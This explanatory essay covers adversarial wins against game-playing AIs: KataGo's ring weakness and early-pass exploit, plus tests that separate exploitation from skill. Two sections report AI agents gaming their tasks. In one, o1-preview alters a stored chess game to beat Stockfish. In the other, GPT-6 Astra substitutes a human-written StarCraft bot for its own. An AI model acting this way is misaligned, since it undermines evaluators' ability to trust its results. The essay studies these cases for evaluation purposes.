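White plays poorly from the start. By move 9 KataGo, playing Black, estimates its chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human would also be happy with Black's position. At move 20 White starts building a group in one quarter of the board that looks dead by any normal standard. Elsewhere White mostly plays close to the edge and lets Black take the centre. Pelrine and his colleagues suspect that this helps White later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it leaves many of White's moves there unanswered.

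At move 74, White begins to use its "dead" stones. Over more than 100 moves, it surrounds Black's stones in the top left, which have by now joined into a closed ring. White's stones inside the ring occupy some of its liberties, while those outside cut it off from the rest of the board.

Until White's move 189, Black can still save the ring and win by a huge margin. Someone who had played Go for only a few months might find one of the saving moves, but KataGo plays elsewhere. After move 189 the ring can't escape. The game goes on for another 109 moves, and White wins by 83.5 points.

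KataGo's author, David Wu, has a hypothesis about why rings cause trouble. The network may estimate a group's safety by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information could keep going round without the network detecting that it has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe even if it could be captured. Self-play would seldom have corrected this mistake, because rings are rare in ordinary games.

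Results on smaller boards support the idea that the adversary depends on the ring. It sets up rings, and wins, only on boards of at least 12 by 12 lines. Pelrine also examined ten games that the adversary lost. In each, it had built a ring or come within one stone of doing so. In four of them, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but let KataGo save the ring. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement, usually with moves that a player far ahead might make anyway to finish the game.

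*Cyclic attack*, another page of the website, lists ten sample games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. Such lopsided scores make sense for a player that gives up most of the board to prepare a single capture and is left with almost nothing if that capture fails.

### How the adversary arrived at the ring

The researchers sampled games from different stages of training to see how the strategy developed. At first the adversary won mainly against the weakest KataGo network, and Pelrine could find no consistent plan. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary had a recognisable method. It led KataGo into building a huge group with few liberties and surrounded that group with single stones that KataGo could have captured. KataGo often lost everything by filling one of its own last two liberties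 to connect two groups.

This worked well against KataGo without search but almost never against KataGo with 4,096 visits. KataGo could usually save the group until the move before its capture, so a little look-ahead was enough to spot the danger. From about 270 million training steps, the adversary relied mostly on rings, but until nearly 500 million steps it kept losing to opponents that used search. By then it had learned to create rings that were already impossible to save several moves before the capture.

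As the adversary learned to beat stronger networks, its results against the weakest one got worse. Pelrine attributes this to the weak network's habit of playing many unnecessary defensive moves when it is far ahead, as human beginners do. Some of these moves happen to save the large group. The stronger networks make better use of their moves in ordinary games, but this leaves the group exposed.

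### How often the adversary won

The final adversary examined about 600 positions before each move in all of these matches. The table includes results with and without the patch against early passing.

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Unpatched | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
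| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The patch created a new weakness. It forces KataGo to keep playing in some positions where the best move is to pass, and one adversary, whose training started from an early KataGo network, learned to win only by exploiting this. The ring adversary does about as well against KataGo without the patch, so it doesn't rely on that weakness.

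The last two win rates are rough because each is based on only 50 games. The true rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from a little under 60% to a little over 80%, and the difference between 82% and 72% is only five games. Still, the adversary clearly does worse when its opponent uses millions of visits rather than thousands.

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at a little over 128 visits. To make this estimate, they linked matches between programs to games in which the program ELF OpenGo beat four of the world's top 30 professionals 20–0. At 512 visits, they put KataGo more than 600 rating points above the best human, on a scale where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games out of eleven. This method assumes no cycles among the players it links. But the programs used were all trained to play well in general, and the large margin leaves room for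 considerable error.

### Why more search did not save KataGo

Unlimited search would in principle make KataGo play perfectly, but its actual search is limited and guided by the network. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe, defending it looks like a wasted turn. The search corrects this mistake only if it follows the right moves far enough to reach the capture.

Wang and colleagues measured how much search KataGo needs to find winning moves it had missed. Their Go expert chose ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. When KataGo searched those positions again, it chose a winning move in five of the ten with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000. More search therefore helps considerably when the positions stay the same.

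But the adversary had trained against stronger searches too, and it learned to set traps that took more moves to play out. The researchers counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to save the game to the capture of the ring. The average was 6.4 in 25 wins by the older adversary against KataGo at 1,600 visits, and 8.4 in 25 wins by the final adversary against KataGo at ten million. Each extra move multiplies the number of possible continuations.

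Researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits instead. It still chose a losing move in all five. Even ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so a billion would be impractical in a normal game.

### Does beating KataGo this way count as an attack?

A high win rate alone wouldn't show that the adversary exploits anything. A copy of KataGo that trained for longer or searched more deeply could also beat KataGo, simply by being better at Go. Wang and colleagues therefore also looked for evidence that the adversary used little compute and that it was part of a non-transitive cycle, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats a third player, and that player beats the adversary.

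Training the adversary took about 2,223 days of computing on a single V100, a graphics processor common in AI research. KataGo's own training took at least 15,881, so the adversary needed about 14% as much. The adversary played only about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total, but many of them took a lot of computing because KataGo searched so deeply in the later stages of training. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% as much computing as KataGo, won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

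The adversary's training took far less compute than KataGo's, but six years on one processor is still substantial. That figure also excludes the compute that went into KataGo's network, which the adversary consulted throughout. The adversary's use of search during play is more informative. It won most games while examining 600 positions per move against KataGo's ten million. Letting it search further didn't raise its win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits and may have lowered it, whereas a program that wins by playing better Go normally gains from searching more.

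Wang and colleagues acknowledge that beating KataGo with much less training compute doesn't by itself prove exploitation. A more efficient training method might one day produce a program that plays better than KataGo with a fraction of the compute, and they would hesitate to call that an attack. The adversary's loss to a beginner is stronger evidence, because a program that played better Go than KataGo would be very unlikely to lose to one.

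### The novice who beat the adversary

The beginner in this case was Tony Wang, the paper's first author, who had little experience of Go. He played the final adversary twice, once with each colour, and *Human games* records that he won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The researchers then put the adversary on KGS, an online Go server, where the public could play it for a month. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was about 17 kyu, which is still novice level. Amateur ranks run from around 30 kyu, for someone who has just learned the rules, up to 1 kyu, and then through the dan ranks.

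The comparison is flawed because the adversary's search still predicted replies with KataGo's network, so it expected its human opponents to play as KataGo would without search. It may have set traps that no human would fall for and overlooked ordinary human moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model of its opponents would have helped much, since the adversary struggled even against some other versions of KataGo.

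Another reason to think the flaw matters little is that KataGo predicts every opponent's replies with its own network, yet it still crushes novices who play nothing like it. A good Go player can also misjudge what a beginner will do next and still win easily. Tony Wang's two wins, and the rank on KGS, show only that this adversary has little general skill at Go. They don't show that he is hard to exploit, since an adversary trained against a fixed copy of his play would probably beat him too.

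### Other programs share the weakness

The researchers next tried the adversary on two other programs without further training. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Both programs played at settings that usually beat KataGo with 128 visits. *Transfer* gives the limits as 40,000 positions per move for Leela Zero and 80,000 for ELF OpenGo. It also shows two of the wins against Leela Zero, with scores of 354.5 and 367.5. A player gets these scores for owning all 361 points, after the adjustment for White.

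Even the world's best players almost never beat these programs, so a 17-kyu player should not have won any games. But the win rates are far below the adversary's results against KataGo, and they don't show whether the other programs are much less vulnerable or the adversary was poorly prepared for them. Its search still predicted the replies KataGo would make, and the other programs often replied differently. Building and surrounding a ring takes many moves, and a program that prefers a slightly different move along the way can disrupt the plan by accident.

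### A human carries out the attack

A person who understood the strategy could adapt to whatever the program did. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then used the strategy himself, without a computer's help during play. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* places him one level below the top amateur rank, so he is a very good player but would normally have no chance against these programs.

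Pelrine first builds a group and lures the program into surrounding it with a closed ring of stones. He then surrounds the ring from outside, and must make its capture certain before the program reacts. Meanwhile, he must secure enough of the remaining board for the capture to decide the game. In a win against KataGo at 100,000 visits, he had built the inner group by move 36. By move 95, he had created a position in which completing the ring was KataGo's best move. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

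Pelrine also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits and won six of nine games against it at 4,096 visits. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, the strongest program on the server at the time. Someone outside the team ran JBXKata005, which was a version of KataGo. He captured a ring in the fifteenth game too, but JBXKata005 had enough points elsewhere to win.

Pelrine then played JBXKata005 in handicap games, in which the weaker player begins with extra stones on the board. He gave the program three, five and finally nine stones, and won each time. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional who received nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine. The extra stones also made the attack slightly harder to start, because they surrounded Pelrine's inner group from the beginning.

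The handicap games are especially useful for telling exploitation from skill. Pelrine plays Go far better than the adversary does, so ordinary good play could conceivably have contributed to his wins in even games, but nobody can give a superhuman program nine stones and win that way. He also won from different starting positions and against different programs, which shows that the adversary had not just memorised a sequence of moves that confuses one network. The error therefore fits the definition of a systematic miscalculation.

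Other players soon picked up the method. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a discussion among users of another Go server, one participant worked out from the published games that the adversary was using its dead groups to take liberties from inside the ring. That player got a KataGo program to give up a large group, but neglected the rest of the board and lost the game. Another soon posted a win against a version of KataGo that searched only 50 positions per move. Go players have since used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, and *Vision transformer* reports that Golaxy is also vulnerable. The adversary itself won only a few games against programs other than KataGo, so most of the evidence that strong Go programs share this weakness comes from people who learned the method and applied it with better judgement than the adversary.

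## When does a win exploit the rules or the software instead of the opponent?

When the adversary captures KataGo's ring, KataGo loses under any version of the rules. An earlier adversary, also trained by Wang and colleagues, won by getting KataGo to end the game too early, in positions that human players would normally have counted as wins for KataGo. Some critics rejected these wins, saying the researchers had exploited a scoring convention, while the researchers said they had found a real weakness in KataGo.

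### An early pass

The project's website, FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes how the adversary uses the rule that two passes in a row end the game. The adversary takes a small corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo and places some weak stones there. KataGo could easily capture most of those stones and win by a wide margin, but it passes before doing so, and the adversary passes too.

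The winner then depends on the scoring. The researchers used a version of Tromp-Taylor, the standard rules for computer Go, which a program can apply without judging which stones are dead. Each player scores the points their stones occupy or surround, as usual, but an empty area that touches both colours counts for neither player.

A five-by-five board is enough to show the effect. KataGo plays Black (B), the adversary plays White (W), and dots are empty points:

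```
W . . . .
B . . . .
B B B B B
W W W W W
. . . . .
```

Each side has played six stones, and White has a safe group at the bottom. The white stone in the top left corner is dead, because Black can capture it in one move and White can't save it even by moving first. Suppose Black passes, and then White passes. The table leaves out White's bonus for moving second.

| Scoring | Black | White | Nobody |
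|---|---|---|---|
| Tromp-Taylor | 6 | 11 | 8 |
| Dead stone removed first | 15 | 10 | 0 |

Under Tromp-Taylor rules, Black gets nothing for the eight empty points at the top because they touch both black stones and a white one. Human players would agree that the white stone in the corner is dead, remove it and give Black the whole top of the board. If Black had used one move to capture the stone before passing, Black would have won 15–10 by either method.

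The adversary's small corner can decide a game on a full-sized board in the same way. Both sides have played about the same number of stones, so the result depends on territory. If a white stone stops each of Black's empty areas from counting, only White's territory is left to count.

### How little Go it took

The strongest version of this adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against KataGo without search. Without search, KataGo plays at about the level of a weak professional. Training the adversary took about 92,000 games and 20.4 days of computing on a single V100 graphics processor, which is 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

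The adversary did much worse once KataGo could look ahead. It won only 15.3% of games when KataGo used 8 visits per move. A version that predicted replies by running KataGo's full search won 87.8% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16. The adversary in the paper's first draft was more resilient, winning 54% of games against KataGo at 64 visits by examining 4,096 positions per move, but it also did poorly from 128 visits on.

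A little search helps because the mistake is so close to the end of the game. When KataGo's search tries a pass followed by a pass in reply, the game is over, so it uses the actual result instead of the network's estimate. The result of passing therefore appears after two moves, while the capture of a ring may be eight moves away.

Wang and colleagues also wrote some very simple players to see how much skill the trick required. One placed stones at random around the edge of the board and won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search. An older KataGo network lost every game to this player and to another that chose legal moves at random. Their wins usually depended on White's 6.5-point bonus, so the simple players almost never won as Black. The trained adversary won with both colours, often by more than 50 points, so it had learned to do more than obstruct KataGo. It still played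 Go badly, and Tony Wang, the novice who later beat the ring adversary, beat this one overwhelmingly.

### Did KataGo know the rules?

The Reddit user ThatSpysASpy found the published games unconvincing because ordinary scoring removes dead stones, which would have given KataGo the area it supposedly hadn't secured. The user assumed that KataGo had trained under rules closer to human practice, or that something in its training encouraged it to pass once it was far ahead, since people who played against it would otherwise get annoyed. A participant in a LessWrong discussion, *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais*, pointed out that the official Chinese rules provide for removing dead stones. If KataGo's version of those rules did the same, it would beat the adversary.

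Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had lost under rules it was trained and configured to use. The rules varied from game to game during training, and the network received the current rules as part of its input. The experiment used the rule set that appeared most often in training. All the rules that KataGo supports score the board automatically, with no discussion between the players. The researchers had switched off KataGo's optional settings for human opponents, including one that makes it more likely to pass when the game looks nearly over.

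They had also made Tromp-Taylor slightly more lenient. Before counting, the program removed stones from areas where they could not survive even if their owner made every move from then on. The white stone in the small example stays on the board under this rule, because White could build a living group at the top if Black only passed.

Two details give the critics some support. When the researchers tried to copy the adversary's strategy by hand, they succeeded only with the human-friendly passing option turned on. The rules in the experiment were also the most common ones in training, but KataGo's author estimated that they made up only a few percent of the games, or perhaps 10% to 20% if one ignores differences that shouldn't matter here.

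The critics were wrong about how KataGo had been set up, but they were right that the result means little to someone who plays Go by human rules. KataGo correctly identified the dead stones, and a human expert would also have considered the game won. However, it stopped playing while the rules in force still required it to capture those stones. That is a real error under those rules, and an opponent can induce it almost at will, but it would not affect the result of a game between people.

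### A simple fix and a second attack

In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and won the three games in which it did not pass. This doesn't quite prove that passing caused the losses, since KataGo might have passed in games it would have lost anyway. To test this, Wang and colleagues patched KataGo so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left, or when its only legal moves were inside territory it could not lose even if it never moved again.

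The adversary won none of 1,000 games against the patched KataGo and none of 1,600 in a separate run. The patch did not change KataGo's network, so the adversary's earlier wins had depended on the early pass.

The patch makes KataGo unpleasant to play against, because it keeps playing long after the result is clear. The average game against the adversary grew from 95 moves to 421, which is about twice the length of a typical professional game. The patch also relies on knowledge of Go that programmers put in by hand. In a game that people understand less well, they might not know what rule to add.

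Once the repair worked, Wang and colleagues attacked the patched KataGo and produced the ring adversary. The old objection didn't apply to this adversary. In December 2022 a member of a Go forum posted one of the new games in the thread *Ars Technica article about go* (2022) and observed that KataGo's opponent had no dead stones on the board at the end.

### A move so far away that the opponent crashed

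Wang and colleagues note that the passing trick would not work in chess, because a chess game can end in checkmate without both players choosing to stop. But even in a game with a clear ending, an agent can win by making something go wrong on the computer running it.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who use simulated evolution to design programs. An early example comes from a 1997 course at the University of Texas at Austin, where students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Most of the programs searched through possible moves, but one was a neural network whose settings had evolved over many games, with the more successful versions producing the next generation.

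The network could choose squares extremely far from the rest of the game, and evolution favoured versions that did so immediately. The opposing programs expanded their stored board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. The network won these games with moves that did not help it build a row of five.

An infinite board allows moves at any distance, so it's hard to say that the network broke a rule of tic-tac-toe, though it did defy the expectation that a player would win by making a row. Its winning record alone would have looked like good play. The exploit was evident from how the games ended, with opponents out of memory and no row on the board.

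The losses were partly due to flaws in the losing programs. A program that stored only the occupied squares would have needed hardly any memory for a distant move, and a contest between programs may reasonably penalize one that can't handle legal input. The win is therefore evidence of a fault in the opponents' software, but it doesn't show how well they chose their moves.

### Language models against a chess engine

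In the tic-tac-toe contest, the players controlled only their moves. Language models working as agents often have much more freedom, since they can run commands and edit files. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) at Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour by AI systems, tested what models would do with that freedom. They gave each model access to a computer and told it to win against the chess engine Stockfish. The model could enter moves in the normal way, but the instructions did not say it had to win by playing chess.

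OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 45 of 122 runs (37%). It succeeded in seven (about 6%) by changing the stored game instead of outplaying Stockfish. DeepSeek's R1 tried less often and never succeeded. Both are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they act. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried only after the researchers told them normal play would not work.

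The record of each model's commands exposed the tampering. Someone who saw only the results would have concluded that o1-preview had beaten Stockfish seven times and was an extraordinary chess player. The 37% is how often the model tried to bypass the game in this setting, while the 6% depends on how competently it did so and how well the researchers had protected the software.

These models are old, and the figures don't carry over to current ones. Even for the original models, it is debatable how far the figures measure cheating. The task was nearly impossible by fair means, and the models were told only to win. But anyone who asks for a win against a chess engine means a win at chess, and a person would hardly need to be told that. The tampering clearly fits Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming.

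### A borrowed StarCraft player

In October 2026 a language model tried to get around a contest without interfering with the game itself. In the contest, StarSkirmish, each language model has an hour to write a C++ program, or bot, that plays the 1998 strategy game *StarCraft: Brood War*. The bots then play against one another and against bots written by expert human programmers (Europa Press, *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas*, 2026). All of the models' bots have to play as the Protoss, one of the game's three factions.

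*GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that on October 2, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was struggling against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and a human-written bot called Pluto. GPT-6 Astra then downloaded Stardust, a bot Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen wrote in 2020, and tried to use it in place of its own. Stardust also plays as the Protoss, and Kai McPheeters, who created StarSkirmish, called it the top-rated human-written StarCraft bot.

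McPheeters restored Astra's earlier code and let it continue. Europa Press reported that Astra then beat the high-level bots with its own work and had only Pluto left to beat. Two days later, McPheeters asked on social media whether Astra could avoid a score of 0–1000, and soon answered that it could not (Slashdot, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat*, 2026). His posts don't name the opponent. If it was Pluto, the two reports are consistent, and Astra's own bot could beat strong opponents but lost to Pluto 0–1000.

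Kicevski says the task was to build a bot, but Astra tried to import a finished one, Stardust. A recording of the games would not necessarily have shown this. Stardust plays StarCraft very well using legal moves, so any wins would have been honest wins for Stardust. An evaluator who judged only the play would have credited Astra with Nielsen's skill, but the origin of the code revealed the substitution.

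The download isn't evidence of the frustration described in the headline Slashdot carried, because a model searching for the strongest available bot would have done the same thing. Lane (2026), in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*, objects that the model took a human programmer's work. That is a separate problem, because even if Nielsen had given permission, a win by Stardust would have been useless as a measure of how well Astra writes bots.

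### Restating the rules

Evaluators can test all these cases the same way, by writing down the rules as the organisers meant them, including any they thought too obvious to mention, and asking whether the win would still count.

| Win | Rules as the organisers meant them | Would it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Early pass in Go | Tromp-Taylor, exactly as used | Yes |
| Early pass in Go | Human scoring, with dead stones removed | No |
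| Distant tic-tac-toe move | Win by making five in a row | No |
| Altered chess game | Win by legal chess moves | No |
| Imported StarCraft bot | Win with a bot that the model wrote | No |
| Captured ring in Go | Either method of scoring | Yes |

The passing attack appears twice because the answer depends on whose intentions count. Wang and colleagues, who organised the matches, deliberately used Tromp-Taylor rules, partly for their simplicity and partly because KataGo had trained on them. The win is valid under those rules, but not for a Go club that wants to know whether it can trust KataGo to play by the club's own rules. Much of the dispute comes from treating these two cases as one question.

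An organiser could abuse this test after an embarrassing loss by claiming to have meant a rule that excludes the winning strategy. KataGo's supporters could say that real Go excludes rings, and then the ring attack would fail the test too. So the restated rule should be one that the organisers could plausibly have written before the contest, without knowing who would lose or how. "Each model must write its own bot" meets that standard, but a ban on rings doesn't, because no Go player had ever wanted one and a player who knows the idea can defend the ring.

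Restating the rules only removes wins that depend on their wording or on the software around the game. A win that passes this test may still exploit the opponent. Wren's trapped bishop passes however the rules of chess are restated, and the captured ring also passes, though neither winner is very good at the game.

A win that exploits the rules or the software is little evidence of what the winner could have done by other means. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had to give up Stardust and then beat strong bots with its own code.

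## Which tests of play show that a win depended on one opponent's errors?

Wren's trapped bishop and the captured ring count as wins under any sensible version of the rules. An evaluator has to arrange more games to learn whether the winner played better or exploited an error. Four tests need only the results of those games: bringing in a third player, trying the winner against new opponents, comparing how much computing the two sides used, and having someone else take over the loser's position.

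### How many games are enough?

A win rate from a few games is only a rough estimate of the true rate. Researchers often report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time. The Clopper–Pearson method, which Wang and colleagues use, gives an interval of 55% to almost 100% for nine wins in ten games and 82% to 95% for 90 wins in 100. It uses the exact probability of each possible number of wins, so it stays reliable for small samples and for win rates near zero or 100%.

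Showing that a player almost never wins takes many games. If a player has won none of n games, its true win rate is probably below 3/n, so an evaluator would need about 300 games without a win to conclude that the rate is under 1%.

These calculations assume that the games are independent. Two programs that always choose the same move in the same position will keep replaying the same game, so 100 repeated wins provide no more evidence than one. Evaluators can avoid this by varying the opening moves or letting the programs choose moves partly at random.

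### The three-player test

If a player beats an opponent but loses to someone that opponent beats, the three results form a cycle, and the player can't simply be better than the opponent. For example, the ring adversary beat KataGo but lost to Tony Wang, a novice whom KataGo beats.

A cycle contains three wins, though, and the test labels all of them exploitation. KataGo beats amateurs but loses to the adversary, which amateurs beat. The test therefore implies that KataGo is exploiting the amateurs, which is absurd.

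In Wang and colleagues' data, the adversary that tricks KataGo into passing too early beats the strongest KataGo network almost every time when KataGo plays without search. Late in its training, the adversary won only about 22% of games against a much older KataGo network. The newer network is stronger than the older one because it plays better Go, yet it loses to a player that the older one usually beats. An evaluator who knew only these results might wrongly conclude that the newer network was exploiting the older one.

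The third player should therefore be an ordinary one that nobody trained against the winner. The upset should be large, because players of similar strength but different styles can form small cycles even when none of them is exploiting another's errors.

Failing to find a cycle is weaker evidence than finding one, because the third player may be too weak to beat the player being tested. Kellin Pelrine beats KataGo by capturing ring-shaped groups of stones, but he is also a strong amateur who would beat most people at a Go club. An evaluator who recruited the third player there would probably find no cycle and might conclude that Pelrine is superhuman. A professional would complete the cycle by beating Pelrine and losing to KataGo.

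### New opponents

A player who wins through greater skill should also do well against other opponents of about the loser's strength. Wang and colleagues tested two adversaries, one trained against KataGo's strongest network and the other against an older, weaker network. Each did better against the network it had trained against. If the adversary trained against the strongest network had won by playing good Go, it should have done even better against the weaker one.

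The ring adversary's few wins against unrelated programs are harder to interpret. The intervals for its win rate run from about 3% to 12% against Leela Zero and from about 1% to 8% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but higher than a novice would achieve. The adversary is not good at Go in general, but it is also not exploiting an error found only in KataGo.

Testing against new opponents can mislead when they share the loser's error. Pelrine's ring attack worked against several programs, which alone would suggest great skill, but those programs had all learned by similar methods. A fairer test would include opponents that had learned in some other way, such as human professionals.

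An attacker's failure against new opponents doesn't show that those opponents are sound. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) compares six defences for trained agents against 432 attackers, each trained with different settings. The settings that worked best against one defence often did poorly against another, so an attacker may fail only because nobody tuned it for that opponent. According to the study, averaging over attackers can also mislead, since an agent with a good average may still fail catastrophically against a few. Results against new opponents are therefore best reported separately for each opponent.

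### Compute accounting

The winner may simply have trained for longer or looked further ahead. Comparing the computing costs guards against this explanation.

The comparison of training compute depends on what is counted. Wang and colleagues estimated that training their ring adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a later study of defences against such attacks, put the figure at 10%. The estimate for the adversary was the same in both papers, but the later paper's estimate for the same KataGo network was over a third higher.

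The amount of compute used to train an adversary doesn't show whether it wins by exploitation. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a different type of neural network, called a vision transformer, and then trained an adversary that beat it in 78% of games. The adversary still won by capturing rings, even though it had used more than four times as much training compute as its victim, counting the earlier adversary it was built from.

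In another of their matches, an ordinary KataGo network won 66% of games against a version of itself that had trained further against ring adversaries. The ordinary network had used only 77% as much compute, but it wasn't an adversary. Much of the other network's extra compute had gone into the ring adversaries it practiced against, and this practice had apparently made it somewhat weaker in normal play.

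Varying the amount of search during play offers a better comparison. Tseng and colleagues gave each victim more and more search and compared how quickly it began to beat the adversary with how quickly it began to beat a copy of itself limited to 512 visits. If the adversary were about as strong as that copy, the victim should overtake both at a similar rate. The victims needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat their own copies, so extra search helped unusually little against those adversaries.

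More search helped the victim a lot against some other adversaries. Those adversaries were still exploiting errors that an amateur would have avoided, so a victim's quick recovery with more search doesn't mean the winner had outplayed it.

### Putting someone else in the loser's position

The most direct test is to resume the game from a point where the loser could still have saved it, with a different player taking over against the same winner. If the substitute avoids losing, the position wasn't hopeless.

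The substitute should be no better than the loser in ordinary play, because a much stronger player could have saved almost any lost game. It should also have learned differently, because another KataGo network might lose the same ring of stones.

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) describes a test like this on TiZero, an agent that plays the video game Google Research Football. TiZero controls the ten outfield players on its team, and the game's software controls the goalkeeper. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing system and outperformed earlier learned agents by a wide margin.

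The researchers created starting positions by choosing coordinates for the ball and the 20 outfield players. From each position they ran short games in which TiZero controlled both teams, and others in which a substitute took over one team while TiZero kept the other. A goal ended the game and counted as +1 for the team under study, or −1 if that team conceded it. With V for the average result, they calculated

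regret estimate = V(substitute against TiZero) − V(TiZero against TiZero)

Regret is how much better the best possible play would have done than TiZero did. An estimate that uses a substitute for the best possible play is likely to be too low, because the substitute is rarely perfect.

The 51 substitutes were 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and the game's three built-in bots. From random starting positions, TiZero was better than all of them. The researchers then searched for positions where it did worse. They divided the pitch into 160 cells and, for each substitute and each cell the ball could be in, stored the position with the highest regret found so far. The search repeatedly took a stored position, moved the players and the ball slightly at random, and kept the new version if it produced more regret.

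By the end, a nominally weaker substitute did better than TiZero in about 90% of the stored positions. In about 70%, the substitute scored within 128 time steps (a full game lasts 3,000). TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal, while substitutes starting from the same positions kept the ball away from offside players and often scored. The built-in bots are especially useful here because they don't share TiZero's training. They exposed about as much regret as versions from the middle of that training, and unlike TiZero, they regularly passed to teammates with a better chance of scoring.

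The percentages probably overstate how well the substitutes did. Each regret estimate averages only four repetitions, and shots in this game depend partly on luck. Even four goals in four games give a confidence interval of 40% to 100% for the scoring rate. Since the search keeps the positions that score highest, some will have been kept through luck. Replaying them in new games would correct for that. But luck can hardly explain the offside passes and own goals, which are visible in the games.

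### A human as the substitute

Tseng and colleagues use substitution to define a standard for a single agent. A Go program is "human robust" if it never loses through a blunder that a human wouldn't make. The full definition involves an observer who knows everything about the game and may ask a human of ordinary skill to make some of the program's decisions. The program fails if the human, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result, which in Go means winning a game that the program would have lost.

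The observer chooses when the human steps in because the human can't be expected to predict a superhuman program's failures. The word "intentionally" excludes habits that help only by luck. For example, some beginners waste moves capturing stones that are already dead, which happens to protect them from certain attacks. They would lose that protection as they improved.

The standard also applies only to a stated set of opponents. Without this limit, someone could invent an opponent that beats every program but resigns as soon as it detects a human, and no program could meet the standard.

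None of the Go programs that Tseng and colleagues tested met even the weakest version of this standard. An amateur could defend against the ring attacks by capturing the small group inside the ring before losing the ring. The researchers estimate that amateurs could find this defence virtually 100% of the time.

In practice, this test must not reveal which positions are critical. A substitute who is asked to choose only one move will suspect that the move is important, so evaluators could mix the critical positions with ordinary ones and not say which are which.

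The standard distinguishes exploitation from better play fairly well, because a human can't rescue a superhuman program from an opponent that is simply better. But it misses exploits of errors that humans also make, so a program could meet the standard and still lose repeatedly to an opponent that had found one.

### Could the position arise in a real game?

TiZero's worst positions came from a search that could place players anywhere, and a real match might never produce them. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a study of KataGo, has the same problem. It took positions from recorded games and added one or two "meaningless" stones, usually inside territory that already belonged to one side. A stone counted as meaningless if it changed the estimated chance of winning by no more than ten percentage points compared with a pass.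 KataGo itself made these estimates, searching 800 positions.

An attack succeeded if KataGo chose a good move in the original position but, after the stones were added, chose one that cut its chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points, even though the original move was still good. The researchers tried the attack on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, had played against itself.

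| KataGo's visits per move | Games with a successful attack, one stone | Games with a successful attack, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 84% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

The last figure corresponds to 13 games, so its interval runs from 43% to 87%. An attack needed only one bad position per game, and each game had about 600,000 candidates on average. The percentages therefore show that most games contain such a position, but not how often KataGo would encounter one.

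Three amateurs checked 100 examples from the study and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. When given the original good move as a hint, they recognised all the mistakes made without search but only 70% of those made with search. Many of these moves are therefore real errors by the standard of a competent human.

Wang and colleagues object that the positions Lan and colleagues used are unrealistic. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves as input, and in these positions those moves show KataGo wasting its last turn. An attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves could just make it resign. Lan and colleagues found some support for this objection. In one example, the network played correctly once it was given the real last move. They also acknowledge that they had no systematic way of steering KataGo into these positions.

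The winner may be unable to reach a constructed position in real play, which is a serious objection to using such positions to explain a win. The objection matters less to someone who wants to analyse arbitrary positions with KataGo, because a person can set up any legal position and expect a sensible answer. Evaluators who want to explain a win can avoid the problem by taking positions from games the winner won, since it has already shown that it can reach them.

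### When the players share a score

All four tests assume that one player's gain is the other's loss. In a cooperative game, an adversary can ruin its partner's score by ruining its own. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together. Some agents learned to block the plate dispenser so that their partner could never serve a dish. Nobody could do well with such a partner, so the low score doesn't measure the victim's skill. Substituting other cooks for the victim would show this, because they would fail too.

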